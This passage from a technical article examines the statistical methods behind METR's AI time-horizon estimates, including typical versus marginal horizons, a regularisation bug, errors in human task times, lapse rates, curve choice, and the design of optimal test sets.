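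In the notation above, the typical horizon depends on the slope b and the marginal horizon on the flatter slope β. With b = 2, s = 2 and a 50% horizon of an hour, the typical 80% horizon is 30 minutes and the marginal one is about 10 minutes. They differ because, at 80%, harder tasks lower the success rate more than easier tasks raise it. A system with an 80% chance on an average task has a 99.5% chance on a task one standard deviation easier, a gain of about 20 points, and a 7% chance on a task one standard deviation harder, a loss of 73 points. At 50% the gains and losses cancel, so the typical and marginal horizons are equal.

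Moss found a far wider gap between the typical and marginal horizons than in this example. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21.1 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published 15 minutes. Moss treated METR's figures as roughly typical horizons and concluded that they overstated capability at 80% by an order of magnitude. The effect on forecasts was smaller. If growth stays exponential with Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, the typical 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 and the marginal one does so in October 2030.

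Thomas Kwa of METR replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. The fit for one-hour tasks uses every run of every task of about that length, including unusually hard ones. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so it could not produce a typical horizon. Moss conceded that "typical" was the wrong description, but doubted that "marginal" was right either, since METR does not explicitly average over the spread.

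Kwa has the stronger argument. A curve fitted to all the runs estimates the marginal curve, which is the success rate among all tasks of a given length, as far as a logistic shape allows. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve the same way, but they average explicitly over task difficulty, with a spread that can vary with human time.

The estimates still differed. For the latest system in Moss's data at the time, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the typical 80% horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one was 5 minutes, while METR's own estimate was 42 minutes. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built another Bayesian model and also calculated marginal horizons, which for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's estimates.

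Moss's estimate of the spread in difficulty cannot by itself explain the gap between the typical and marginal 80% horizons. One standard deviation of difficulty was equivalent to multiplying a task's length by 4.7, which makes s about 1.55. Even for a perfectly consistent system, a spread of that size would separate the two horizons by less than a factor of four, but Moss's differ by a factor of more than twenty. Tasks with very low discrimination may account for some of the rest, because the chance of success on them stays near 50% however short they are, and a few such tasks hold the average below 80%. Barry suspected that errors in the human times also contribute, because Moss's model treats them as real differences in difficulty, and the times for many long tasks are only estimates.

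The marginal horizon is the right one to use when deciding whether to give a system a task known only by its length. When more is known, such as the system's record on similar tasks, the relevant curve is steeper and its 80% horizon depends on the kind of task.

### One slope or many?

METR fits each AI system's results with a curve that has only two free parameters, so results on hard tasks also affect the horizons at high success levels. Kwa points out in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that getting better at tasks around its 20% horizon can shorten an AI system's 80% horizon.

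For example, the first invented system in the table of six task lengths had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 9.5 minutes. Suppose it succeeds three more times at four hours and six more times at sixteen hours, and its other results stay the same. Logistic regression now gives a slope of 0.47 instead of 0.75. The 50% horizon rises to 165 minutes, but the 80% horizon falls to 8.6 minutes, although the system did no worse at any length.

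A mistake in METR's own fitting procedure moved horizons in the same way. Until 3 March 2026, its software did not simply look for the curve that made the observed results most probable. It maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the runs. The β² term is a regularisation penalty, which pulls the slope towards zero, meaning towards a curve on which task length has no bearing on success. In a research note for METR, Barry explains that this made every fitted curve slightly too shallow.

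A flatter slope can lengthen or shorten the 50% horizon, depending on where most of the tasks lie on the curve. A strong AI system succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so the data fix its curve at a point above 50%. Suppose that point is 70% success on two-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.7, the 50% horizon is 6.7 hours and the 80% horizon is 56 minutes. If a penalty flattens the slope to 0.6, the curve still passes through the same point, but the 50% horizon rises to 8.2 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 49 minutes. For a weak system, the fixed point is below 50%, so a flatter curve shortens both horizons.

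This matches what Barry found. The penalty had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong systems, shortened those of weak ones and generally lowered 80% horizons. METR corrected this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and it changed earlier systems' 80% horizons more than their 50% horizons.

A slope estimated from few tasks is noisy, which could be a good reason to pull slopes towards their average, though there is no good reason to pull them towards zero. Barry also tried pulling them towards their average, and found that predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger. In the limit, all AI systems share a single slope.

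The shared slope's lead in predicting unseen results comes from a test in which Barry left out one task family at a time. For each AI system and each family, he fitted the curve without that system's runs on the family, predicted the system's success rate on each of the family's tasks, and scored the predictions by squared error and by log-likelihood. The shared slope scored better on both measures. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because tasks in the same family are similar.

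Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with the 79 families divided into five groups. They used 12 measures, combining four ways of scoring predictions with three ways of weighting tasks. The shared slope did worse on only one measure, which weighted all tasks equally and scored only how accurately the fit located the point of 50% success.

The two tests show that METR's data are too thin to measure differences in slope reliably, but they don't prove that the true slopes are equal. If the true slopes differ by 10% from system to system but each estimate is off by 25%, the average slope will predict better than the separate ones. A difference in fitted slopes may also come entirely from the tasks. If difficulty varies more among ten-hour tasks than among ten-minute tasks, a system with a long horizon will have a shallower curve than one with a short horizon, even if both are equally consistent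 on any given task.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of about five instead of ten. A shared slope makes this ratio the same for every AI system, so the 80% horizon adds no information beyond the 50% horizon. The widening gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons since early 2025 is therefore weak evidence that reliability is lagging.

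### Errors in the human times

A marginal horizon should reflect differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length, because users will meet both easy and hard ones. Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans should be excluded, and Kwa expects that removing them would steepen METR's curves and raise the 80% horizons.

Barry estimated the size of the errors with a statistical model that treats the time of each successful human attempt as the task's true time multiplied by a random factor. He estimated the spread of that factor from tasks that several people completed. Its standard deviation is 0.78 on the natural-log scale, so a typical attempt is off by a factor of about 2.2, and 80% of attempts fall within roughly a factor of three of the true time. Averaging n attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.78/√n. With two attempts it is 0.55, or a factor of 1.7.

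For tasks that no one completed under timed conditions, METR uses a time estimated by a researcher or another expert. Barry measured the error of such estimates on tasks that had both an advance estimate and successful attempts. The errors had a standard deviation of 1.05 in natural-log units, or a factor of 2.9. On tasks with estimated times, errors of this size would account for nearly half of the variance that Moss attributed to difficulty.

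The estimates are also concentrated among the longest tasks, on which the 50% horizons of the strongest AI systems now depend. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of METR's tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Among tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured times for only five of 31 when it enlarged the suite in January 2026.

Errors in the human times affect 50% and 80% horizons differently. The most extreme values in any noisy set of measurements tend to be exaggerated, so many of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures. A strong AI system that completes them gets credit for longer work than it did, which makes its 50% horizon too long. The 80% horizon tends to be too short, because some long tasks are listed as short ones and the system's failures on them flatten the curve. If a ten-hour task is listed as one hour, for example, a failure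 on it is recorded at a length where the system usually succeeds. Listing a six-minute task as an hour has a smaller effect, since it only adds successes where they are already common.

Barry first tried a crude remedy, capping every human time at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent systems fell by 10 to 15%, and some remained above eight hours. Greatly inflated time estimates for a few very long tasks therefore don't explain why these horizons are long.

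He then used SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, which estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it:

1. Fix the size of the errors already in the data. Barry used 0.78/√n for tasks with n successful human attempts and 1.05 for estimated times, and assumed no error for the tasks of 1 to 30 seconds.
2. Add further random errors to the human times, with k times the variance of the existing ones. Barry created 200 altered datasets for each value of k and refitted the success curve to each.
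3. Fit a smooth curve to the way the horizon changes with k. Barry used an exponential curve, on which each extra dose of noise multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
4. Extend that curve backwards to k = −1. The real data, at k = 0, already contain one dose of error, so k = −1 stands for data with none.

For example, if a measured horizon is 10 hours and one extra dose of noise raises it to 12.5 hours on average, each dose multiplies the horizon by 1.25. Removing one dose gives a corrected horizon of 8 hours.

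For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction had very different effects on the separate and shared slopes.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, uncorrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | about 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | about 1 h 35 min | 1 h 30 min |

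The correction reduces the gap between the two fits at 50% from more than three and a half hours to 13 minutes. The shared slope hardly changes, probably because it is based on all the AI systems. Many of these have thresholds among shorter tasks with measured times, so errors in the longest tasks affect the shared slope less. Much of the difference between Claude Opus 4.6's own slope and the shared one may therefore come from errors in the human times.

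The corrected figures are still rough. SIMEX extrapolates to a noise level at which there are no data, and the result depends on Barry's estimate of the noise. In the simulations for Claude Opus 4.6, one extra dose of noise sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Overall, Barry thinks errors in the human times might inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest systems enough to warrant a 30% cut, though he could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of AI systems before Claude Opus 4.5.

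Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of this. When he dropped the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6's uncorrected 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of RE-Bench tasks on which it had scored highly.

### Why the doubling time is more secure

The growth rate is much less sensitive to errors in the human times. If all the times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time is unchanged. An error that grows with task length does affect the doubling time, but only slightly over a long enough period. METR's longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were really half as long as METR estimates, relative to the shortest, an AI trend across the whole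 range would contain about 12 doublings instead of 13.

The same error matters more over a shorter period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, or three and a half doublings, and losing one doubling would cut that growth to about sixfold. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could be misjudging the 2025 acceleration in this way, because most of its longer tasks lack measured human times.

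ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 supports the view that growth rates are known more securely than horizons. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about each task's human time, including the evidence from failed attempts, through to the horizons and then to the doubling time. The doubling time moved by less than 10%. The typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3, close to the 2.2 that Barry's 0.78 implies.

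The reanalysis also shows that corrections can shift horizon estimates in opposite directions. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons, while Barry's SIMEX correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%. Nobody has yet combined the two corrections, so it isn't clear whether METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is too high or too low.

The doubling time could still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks. The measured times for those tasks would then be shorter than an average participant would have needed. This would make the horizons of the best AI systems too short compared with those of weaker ones, and true growth would be faster than METR's trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this because the public data don't show which person attempted which task, and has asked METR for those records.

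## How do failures on easy tasks and the assumed curve shape move the estimate?

A single failure on a very easy task can move a 50% time horizon by hours. Suppose an AI system attempts tasks of five lengths, with 20 runs at each. It succeeds in every run at one, four and 15 minutes, in 18 runs at one hour and in 14 at four hours. Logistic regression puts its 50% horizon at 7.2 hours. If one of the one-minute runs had failed, the estimate would have been 17.8 hours.

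| Result at one minute | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 1.32 | 7.2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 19 of 20 | 0.70 | 17.8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 19 of 20, fitted with a lapse rate of 1% | 1.33 | 7.3 hours | 2.5 hours |

Logistic regression picks the curve with the highest total log probability, which is the sum, over all the runs, of the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to each outcome. A run with an even chance of success adds −0.7 whether it succeeds or fails. A run with a 99.9% chance adds ln 0.999, or −0.001, if it succeeds and ln 0.001, or −6.9, if it fails. One such failure lowers the total as much as ten runs at even odds, or nearly 7,000 successes on runs with a 99.9% chance.

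On the first curve in the table, a one-minute run has only a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing. If one fails, the fit has to raise that chance. But a logistic curve without a lapse rate must approach 100% success for very short tasks, so it can only come down at one minute by becoming flatter everywhere. Because the flatter curve still has to stay close to the results at one and four hours, it ends up lower than the old curve on tasks shorter than 2.5 hours and higher on longer ones, where there are few results to keep it low.

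With a lapse rate of 1%, a failure on an easy task lowers the total by at most 4.6, however steep the curve is. The curve no longer has to flatten to fit the failure, and the 50% horizon returns to about seven hours.

### Lapses in human observers

Psychophysicists met this problem long before anyone fitted curves to AI systems. Wichmann and Hill (2001) illustrate it with an imaginary observer who has to detect a faint visual signal in six blocks of 50 trials. In the easiest block, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last one, guesses, and is wrong. That one error lowers the block's success rate from 100% to 98% and the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560. When Wichmann and Hill also estimated a lapse rate from the data, they got 1.4%, and the slope stayed close to its original value, at 1.062.

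They then ran 672,000 simulations to see how much lapses matter in ordinary experiments. Each simulated experiment had between 120 and 960 trials, spread over six signal strengths, and the true lapse rate ranged from zero to 5%. Assuming no lapses made the fitted slope up to 30% too shallow. Threshold errors were smaller, up to about 8% of the range of signal strengths. Designs with very easy trials had the largest errors.

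More trials reduced the random error but not the bias. This made the bias more misleading, because the confidence interval shrank around the wrong value. With 960 trials, the 95% interval often excluded the true value. Running an AI system more times on the same tasks would not remove this kind of error either.

Wichmann and Hill advise against leaving out the easy trials, because they carry a lot of information about the slope and an experimenter can't know beforehand exactly which trials will be easy. Even designs with no success rates above 80% gave biased thresholds. They recommend estimating the lapse rate along with the threshold and slope, but keeping it between zero and 6%. In their simulations this removed nearly all the bias with 480 trials or more, though 120 trials were too few for some designs. The estimated lapse rate was itself inaccurate because lapses are rare, but its only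 purpose was to reduce bias in the threshold and slope.

A simpler option is to fix the lapse rate at a small constant, such as 1%. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999), in *Fitting the psychometric function*, call this a common default and warn that a wrong value can bias the threshold by an unknown amount. Wichmann and Hill found that a constant worked only if it was within about one percentage point of the true rate. In Wichmann's experiments, a single observer's fitted lapse rate varied between 0% and 5%.

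Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed that ignoring lapses causes serious bias, but found that the proposed remedy, a free lapse rate, leaves systematic errors in both threshold and slope. On a web page about this work, Prins adds that the errors were worst when an adaptive method had chosen the signal strengths. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting psychometric functions, the problem arises when few or no trials are easy enough for the observer to be near the ceiling, because the data then contain almost no information about lapses. METR's suite has plenty of easy tasks, which take 1 to 30 seconds.

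Lucky guesses on hard tasks can also distort the fit. Wichmann and Hill note in *The psychometric function I* that the fit is just as sensitive to unexpected results where the predicted success rate is close to zero as where it is close to one. If a weak AI system succeeds in 6 of 20 runs at one minute, 2 of 20 at four minutes and none at 16 minutes, one hour or four hours, its 50% horizon is 34 seconds. A single lucky success at four hours would flatten the curve and cut the horizon to 13 seconds. METR's long tasks are practically impossible to guess, so lapses are the greater concern for strong systems.

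### The easy-task experiment

METR's standard curve has a lapse rate of zero, although AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. In METR's research note on modelling assumptions, Barry tested how much those failures matter for Claude Opus 4.6. He counted every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success and refitted the curve. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours.

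The two pairs of horizons imply slopes of about 0.6 and 0.95. The next table gives the approximate success rates on the two curves.

| Human time | Real results | Easy tasks all counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 5.6 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The real failures on short tasks rule out the steeper curve. On a one-minute task, a single failure favours the flatter curve as strongly as about 120 successes favour the steeper one. Once Barry removed those failures, the fit could follow the fall in success on longer tasks more closely. The curves cross at about 5.6 hours, and because the 50% point lies beyond the crossing, the steeper curve falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Removing the failures on short tasks therefore lowered the estimated 50% point, even though the results on long tasks had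 not changed.

Among the systems Barry examined, only Claude Opus 4.6 had a substantially lower 50% horizon after this change. Its horizon was the closest to the longest tasks in METR's suite. A weaker system fails many of the long tasks, and those failures keep a flat curve from predicting too much success on them. If METR had included hundred-hour tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed them all, its failures on easy tasks would have affected its estimate much less too.

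Barry's edited record is a test of the method, so the 9 hours is not a corrected horizon. The failures on easy tasks really happened, and anyone who gives the system short tasks will see failures like them. They should lower the estimated success rate on short tasks, but they are poor evidence that the system can do longer tasks.

It is also doubtful that most of the failures on easy tasks were lapses in the psychophysicist's sense. Barry found that dropping all tasks of 1 to 30 seconds changed horizons by less than 10%. The failures that affect the estimate are therefore probably on tasks of 30 seconds to 15 minutes. Those tasks may be harder for AI than their human times suggest, or their human times may be wrong.

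### Which curve fits best?

Barry tried to make the estimate less sensitive to such failures by giving all AI systems the same slope, changing the curve, or changing how it was fitted.

| Method | What changes |
|---|---|
| Reliability ceiling | The logistic curve is multiplied by 0.995, which leaves at least a 0.5% chance of failure on every task |
| Cauchy curve | An S-shaped curve that approaches zero and 100% much more slowly replaces the logistic |
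| Weibull curve | A survival curve replaces the logistic, and failure plays the part of death |
| Least squares | The fit minimises the squared gaps between predicted and observed success rates, using a logistic or Cauchy curve |
| Local regression | A separate straight line fits the data around each task length, with the nearest tasks counting most |
| Monotone spline | Smoothly joined polynomial pieces form a curve that may not rise as tasks get longer |
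| Isotonic regression | The fit assumes only that success never rises with task length |

Of the formulas, the Cauchy curve is least affected by unexpected results. If a Cauchy and a logistic curve are equally steep in the middle, the Cauchy gives about a 1 in 17 chance of failure where the logistic gives 1 in 1,000. A failure there lowers the log-likelihood by 2.8 under the Cauchy, compared with 6.9 under the logistic. Least squares also limits the effect of unexpected results, because the squared error of a single prediction can't exceed 1, whereas the log-likelihood penalty has no limit.

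The Weibull curve offers no such protection, because its failure probability on very short tasks shrinks towards zero as a power of human time, just as the logistic curve's does. The two curves differ more on long tasks. With both shape parameters at 0.6, a task 16 times as long as the 50% horizon has a 16% chance of success on the logistic curve and under 3% on the Weibull.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Most other systems varied less. Barry's published adjustments imply that the reliability ceiling alone lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to a little over 11 and raised the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 77. This drop in the 50% horizon is about a quarter of the drop in the easy-task experiment. Barry took the 0.5% failure rate from research on human reliability,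 which suggests rates of 0.5 to 1% on trivial tasks, and says he did not consider the exact value carefully. Given Wichmann and Hill's findings on fixed lapse rates, it would be safer to estimate the ceiling from the AI systems' own results.

Predictions for unseen task families do little to settle which method to use. The shared-slope logistic curve scored slightly ahead of local regression, the Weibull curve, the reliability ceiling and METR's ordinary logistic curve. Barry does not include the Cauchy curve, the monotone spline or isotonic regression in that group. Changing the method can therefore move a horizon by hours without making predictions noticeably better or worse.

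Theory might be a better guide if we knew how AI systems fail during a task. Hamilton (2026), whose Weibull fit Barry followed, and Ord both took shape parameters below 1 as a sign that failure rates decline as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we can't infer this from the curve. Any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, with different rates for different tasks. Even failure rates that rise during each task could produce it. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant failure rates, a Weibull fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, which Hamilton would have read as a falling rate.

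Repeated runs contain more information, but using them to study what happens within a task requires the further assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao found that this assumption failed in an experiment with the open model Qwen3-8B. Among runs that were correct through step 18, the model failed between steps 19 and 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Adding steps made the earlier ones harder, mostly because the input was longer.

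The logistic curve is therefore best treated as a convenient summary. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's formula to a collection of mathematical programming problems, similarly says that the logistic curve, unlike a constant failure rate, isn't tied to one pattern of decay but needs an extra parameter for each AI system.

### Three horizons from two numbers

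With only two parameters, the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons cannot vary independently. On a logistic curve, they satisfy

th(0.2) × th(0.8) = th(0.5)²

Under the assumed curve, any two of the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons determine the third. Claude Opus 4.6's published horizons of 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80% therefore imply a 20% horizon of about 123 hours. That is four times the length of METR's longest task, so the data can't be used to check it. Because the horizons are linked, better results on hard tasks can also shorten the 80% horizon.

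In its January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR agrees that a monotone spline would be better. It had kept the logistic curve partly because it was easy to understand, and because the 80% horizon began as little more than a robustness check. Computing time was another reason, since reproducing the whole analysis takes around 300,000 fits, mostly for the confidence intervals. The hardest obstacle to remove was that METR judged it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of additional parameters.

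### A bend shared by all AI systems

Nguyen and Fithian found a way to afford a more flexible curve, by making all AI systems share its shape. Nguyen and Fithian's first model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of one AI system. The slope β and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI, are the same for every system. If f is a straight line, the model is METR's logistic curve with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a monotone spline, made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at four points between the shortest and longest tasks. They fix its values at the two ends, because otherwise stretching f and shrinking β would leave every prediction unchanged. All 26 AI systems in their data help determine f, so one system's failures on a few easy tasks have much less influence on it.

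Their second model is a form of item response theory (IRT). It gives each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect covers whatever makes a whole family of tasks easier or harder for AI than expected from its human times. If AI systems do unexpectedly badly on one crossword, for example, the model raises its difficulty estimates for other crosswords too. The task effect covers whatever is specific to a single task. Both effects average zero. The difficulty then replaces f in the first formula. Because the model includes a family effect, it does not need METR's 1/√n weights.

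The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. METR's straight line can't fit this flat stretch, so it gives inaccurate estimates of success there for systems of intermediate ability.

The flat stretch also makes horizons within it unstable. In the first model, a system's 50% horizon is the human time at which f equals α/β. If f rises only a third as steeply as usual, an ability gain that would normally double the horizon multiplies it by eight. The effect of a small error in the ability estimate grows in the same way.

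To judge the fits, Nguyen and Fithian scored the estimated horizons directly. For a success level q, each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon adds a penalty of q, and each success on a longer task adds 1 − q. At 80%, for example, a failure below the horizon adds 0.8 and a success above it adds 0.2. Setting the horizon too long or too short therefore raises the expected penalty. They averaged the scores over success levels within five percentage points of 50% and of 80%, because the score at any single level is noisy. They also used two measures of how well the whole curve predicts success.

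Both models had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic curve on task families left out of the fit, for all 12 combinations of score and weighting. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mostly from the pooled results.

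The 50% horizons of the same group of systems changed the most, and some moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The strongest systems' curves hardly changed. Nguyen and Fithian's spline therefore affects the history of the trend more than the latest horizons, whereas the easy-task experiment had its largest effect on Claude Opus 4.6.

Moss saw less of a bend. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, he assumed a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, looked at how far the tasks lay from it, and judged the fit decent. But tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that this kind of check could easily miss a local flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's evidence is stronger, since they fitted the bend and tested it on other task families. The bend may still be specific to METR's tasks and not apply generally to work that takes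 people 2 to 30 minutes.

If the bend is real, equal ratios between time horizons do not always represent equal progress. METR's published plot is still a good record of ability. The abilities from Nguyen and Fithian's second model, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on METR's plot therefore represent roughly equal gains in ability, but its labels in minutes are unreliable around the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons give better values in minutes, but the distances between them are harder to compare.

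### What flexibility costs

A flexible curve needs enough data at each task length because it relies less on results at other lengths. Suppose we locate a 50% horizon using only the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's enlarged suite, and the AI system either always succeeds or always fails at each task. Near 50%, the standard error of the success rate is about nine percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, one standard error corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in human time, so the 95% interval runs from less than a third of the estimated horizon to more than three times it.

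Local regression can fail to produce a horizon. When Barry added random errors to the human times, the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes never fell to 50%. A logistic curve with a falling slope always reaches 50%, though possibly beyond the longest task.

Sharing a spline across systems reduces this problem in the middle of the range, where many systems have both successes and failures. Barry's separate splines did not beat the shared-slope logistic curve, but Nguyen and Fithian's shared spline did. However, sharing a spline can't provide information about tasks no system has attempted. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might level off or rise more steeply beyond the current limit of 30 hours, and only results on longer tasks could show which.

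## Which tasks tell us most about a threshold?

If the slope is already known, the most informative tasks are those at the threshold, where success and failure are equally likely. A hypothetical AI system with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 completes about 99% of ten-second tasks, so one more success on such a task hardly changes the estimate of its threshold. Either a success or a failure on a four-hour task would change the estimate more.

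Fisher information, which measures how much a tester can expect one run to narrow an estimate, puts a number on this. For METR's logistic curve, the derivation takes three steps:

1. Let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of one run is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), where p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).
2. Differentiate with respect to ln h. The result is β(y − p), so a success pulls the estimate up in proportion to 1 − p, and a failure pulls it down in proportion to p.
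3. Square this and average over the two outcomes: p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p).

The information peaks at β²/4, when p is one half. Information from independent runs adds up, and the standard error is roughly one over the square root of the total. With n runs, it is therefore at least

SE(ln h) = 2/(β√n)

With 100 runs and a slope of 0.6, the standard error is 0.33 on the natural-log scale, or a factor of 1.4 in the horizon. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

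| Success rate | Human time for the invented system | Information per run, relative to the maximum | Runs needed to match 100 at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 100% | 100 |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 64% | 156 |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 36% | 278 |
| 95% | 1.8 minutes | 19% | 526 |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4% | 2,525 |

*Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) suggests as a general guide that success rates in an informative experiment should lie between 15% and 85%. A run at either limit still gives about half the maximum information.

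Guessing moves the best point upwards. Shen and Richards (2012), in *A maximum-likelihood procedure for estimating psychometric functions*, give a formula for what psychophysicists call the sweet point, the success rate at which a trial is most informative about the threshold. With a guess rate g and no lapses, it is

p = (2g + 1 + √(1 + 8g))/(3 + √(1 + 8g))

A task is most informative at a success rate of 50% when nobody can guess the answer, 68% with four options and 81% with two. Guessing also reduces the maximum information a task can provide. At these success rates, a four-option question provides about 62% of the information of a task that nobody can guess, and a two-option question provides 36%.

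The information formula includes a factor of β², so a steep curve helps a great deal. The same formula holds in item response theory (IRT), with the item's discrimination in place of β. Testers could work with a steeper curve if they knew how hard each task was for AI, and not just how long it takes humans. In the earlier illustration of how a spread of difficulty flattens the curve, the slope was 2 for tasks of known difficulty and 0.78 for tasks known only by their length. With the steeper slope, each run at the threshold would give between six and seven times as much information. But this information is about ability on the difficulty scale, and converting it into hours brings back the uncertainty about how difficulty relates to human time.

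### Measuring the slope as well

Tasks at the threshold are useless for measuring the slope. Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to β gives (y − p)(ln h − ln t), so the information about the slope is

p(1 − p)(ln h − ln t)²

A task's information about the slope is zero when t equals h, because every curve with that horizon passes through 50% there, however steep it is. Farther from the threshold, the squared distance grows while p(1 − p) shrinks, and their product is greatest at success rates of 8.3% and 91.7%. In *Logistic regression in three-point designs* (2004), Vågerö and Sundberg calculate these rates for clinical trials.

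A tester who wants to estimate both the threshold and the slope has to compromise. The usual criterion, D-optimality, makes the joint region of uncertainty for the two parameters as small as possible. For a logistic curve, this means placing half the runs at a success rate of 82.4% and half at 17.6%, where the log-odds are 1.543 and −1.543. *The Statistical Compass* (June 2026) calls these points the two shoulders of the curve. Harry Levitt gave similar advice in psychoacoustics in 1971, according to Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992) in *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*. He advised placing trials one standard deviation either side of the mean, which on a cumulative normal curve means 16% and 84%.

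| Aim | Best success rates | Human times for the invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with the slope known | 50% | 4 hours |
| Threshold and slope together | 82% and 18% | 18 minutes and 52 hours |
| Slope | 92% and 8% | 4.4 minutes and 218 hours |
| Lapse rate | As close to the ceiling as possible | A few seconds |

Even for a system with a four-hour horizon, the 18% point lies beyond the longest task in METR's January 2026 suite.

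Two difficulties are enough if the success curve is logistic. Yang and Stufken (2009), in *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters*, proved that for such a curve, any more complicated design can be replaced by a two-point one that is at least as good under the common criteria. But as Atkinson and Woods point out, a design with only as many test points as parameters leaves no way to check the curve's shape, since some logistic curve will pass through any two success rates that fall as difficulty rises.

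A third point allows some checking of the curve's shape. If a third of the runs are at the threshold, the best outer points move to 86.4% and 13.6%, according to Vågerö and Sundberg. By the same criterion, this design is still about 93% as efficient as the two-point one. It could miss a local bend, such as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's data, which is a good reason to spread tasks more widely than the formulas imply.

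The two kinds of information also help explain why failures on easy tasks disturb METR's fits so much. For the invented system, a ten-second task provides only 5% of the maximum information about the threshold but 54% of the maximum about the slope. A suite with many very short tasks therefore measures the slope mostly at the short-task end of the curve, and the fit applies that slope at the long-task end.

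### The error of a high threshold

A horizon at any level other than 50% depends on the estimates of both h and β. With c = ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds at success level q, the q-horizon satisfies

ln th(q) = ln h − c/β

Under the 18%/82% design the errors in h and β are approximately uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance simply add:

1. At both test points p(1 − p) is 0.145. The variance of ln h is therefore 1/(0.145nβ²), or 6.9/(nβ²).
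2. Each run has 0.145 × 1.543²/β² of information about the slope. Since 1.543² is 2.38, the variance of β is 6.9β²/(2.38n).
3. A small error in β changes c/β by c/β² times that error. The slope therefore adds 6.9c²/(2.38nβ²).

The total is

Var(ln th(q)) = 6.9(1 + c²/2.38)/(nβ²)

With 100 runs and a slope of 0.6, it gives these errors:

| Success level | One standard error, as a factor | 95% interval, as a factor either way | Runs needed for the precision of the first row |
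|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.55 | 2.4 | 100 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 181 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 4.4 | 303 |
| 95% | 2.6 | 6.3 | 464 |
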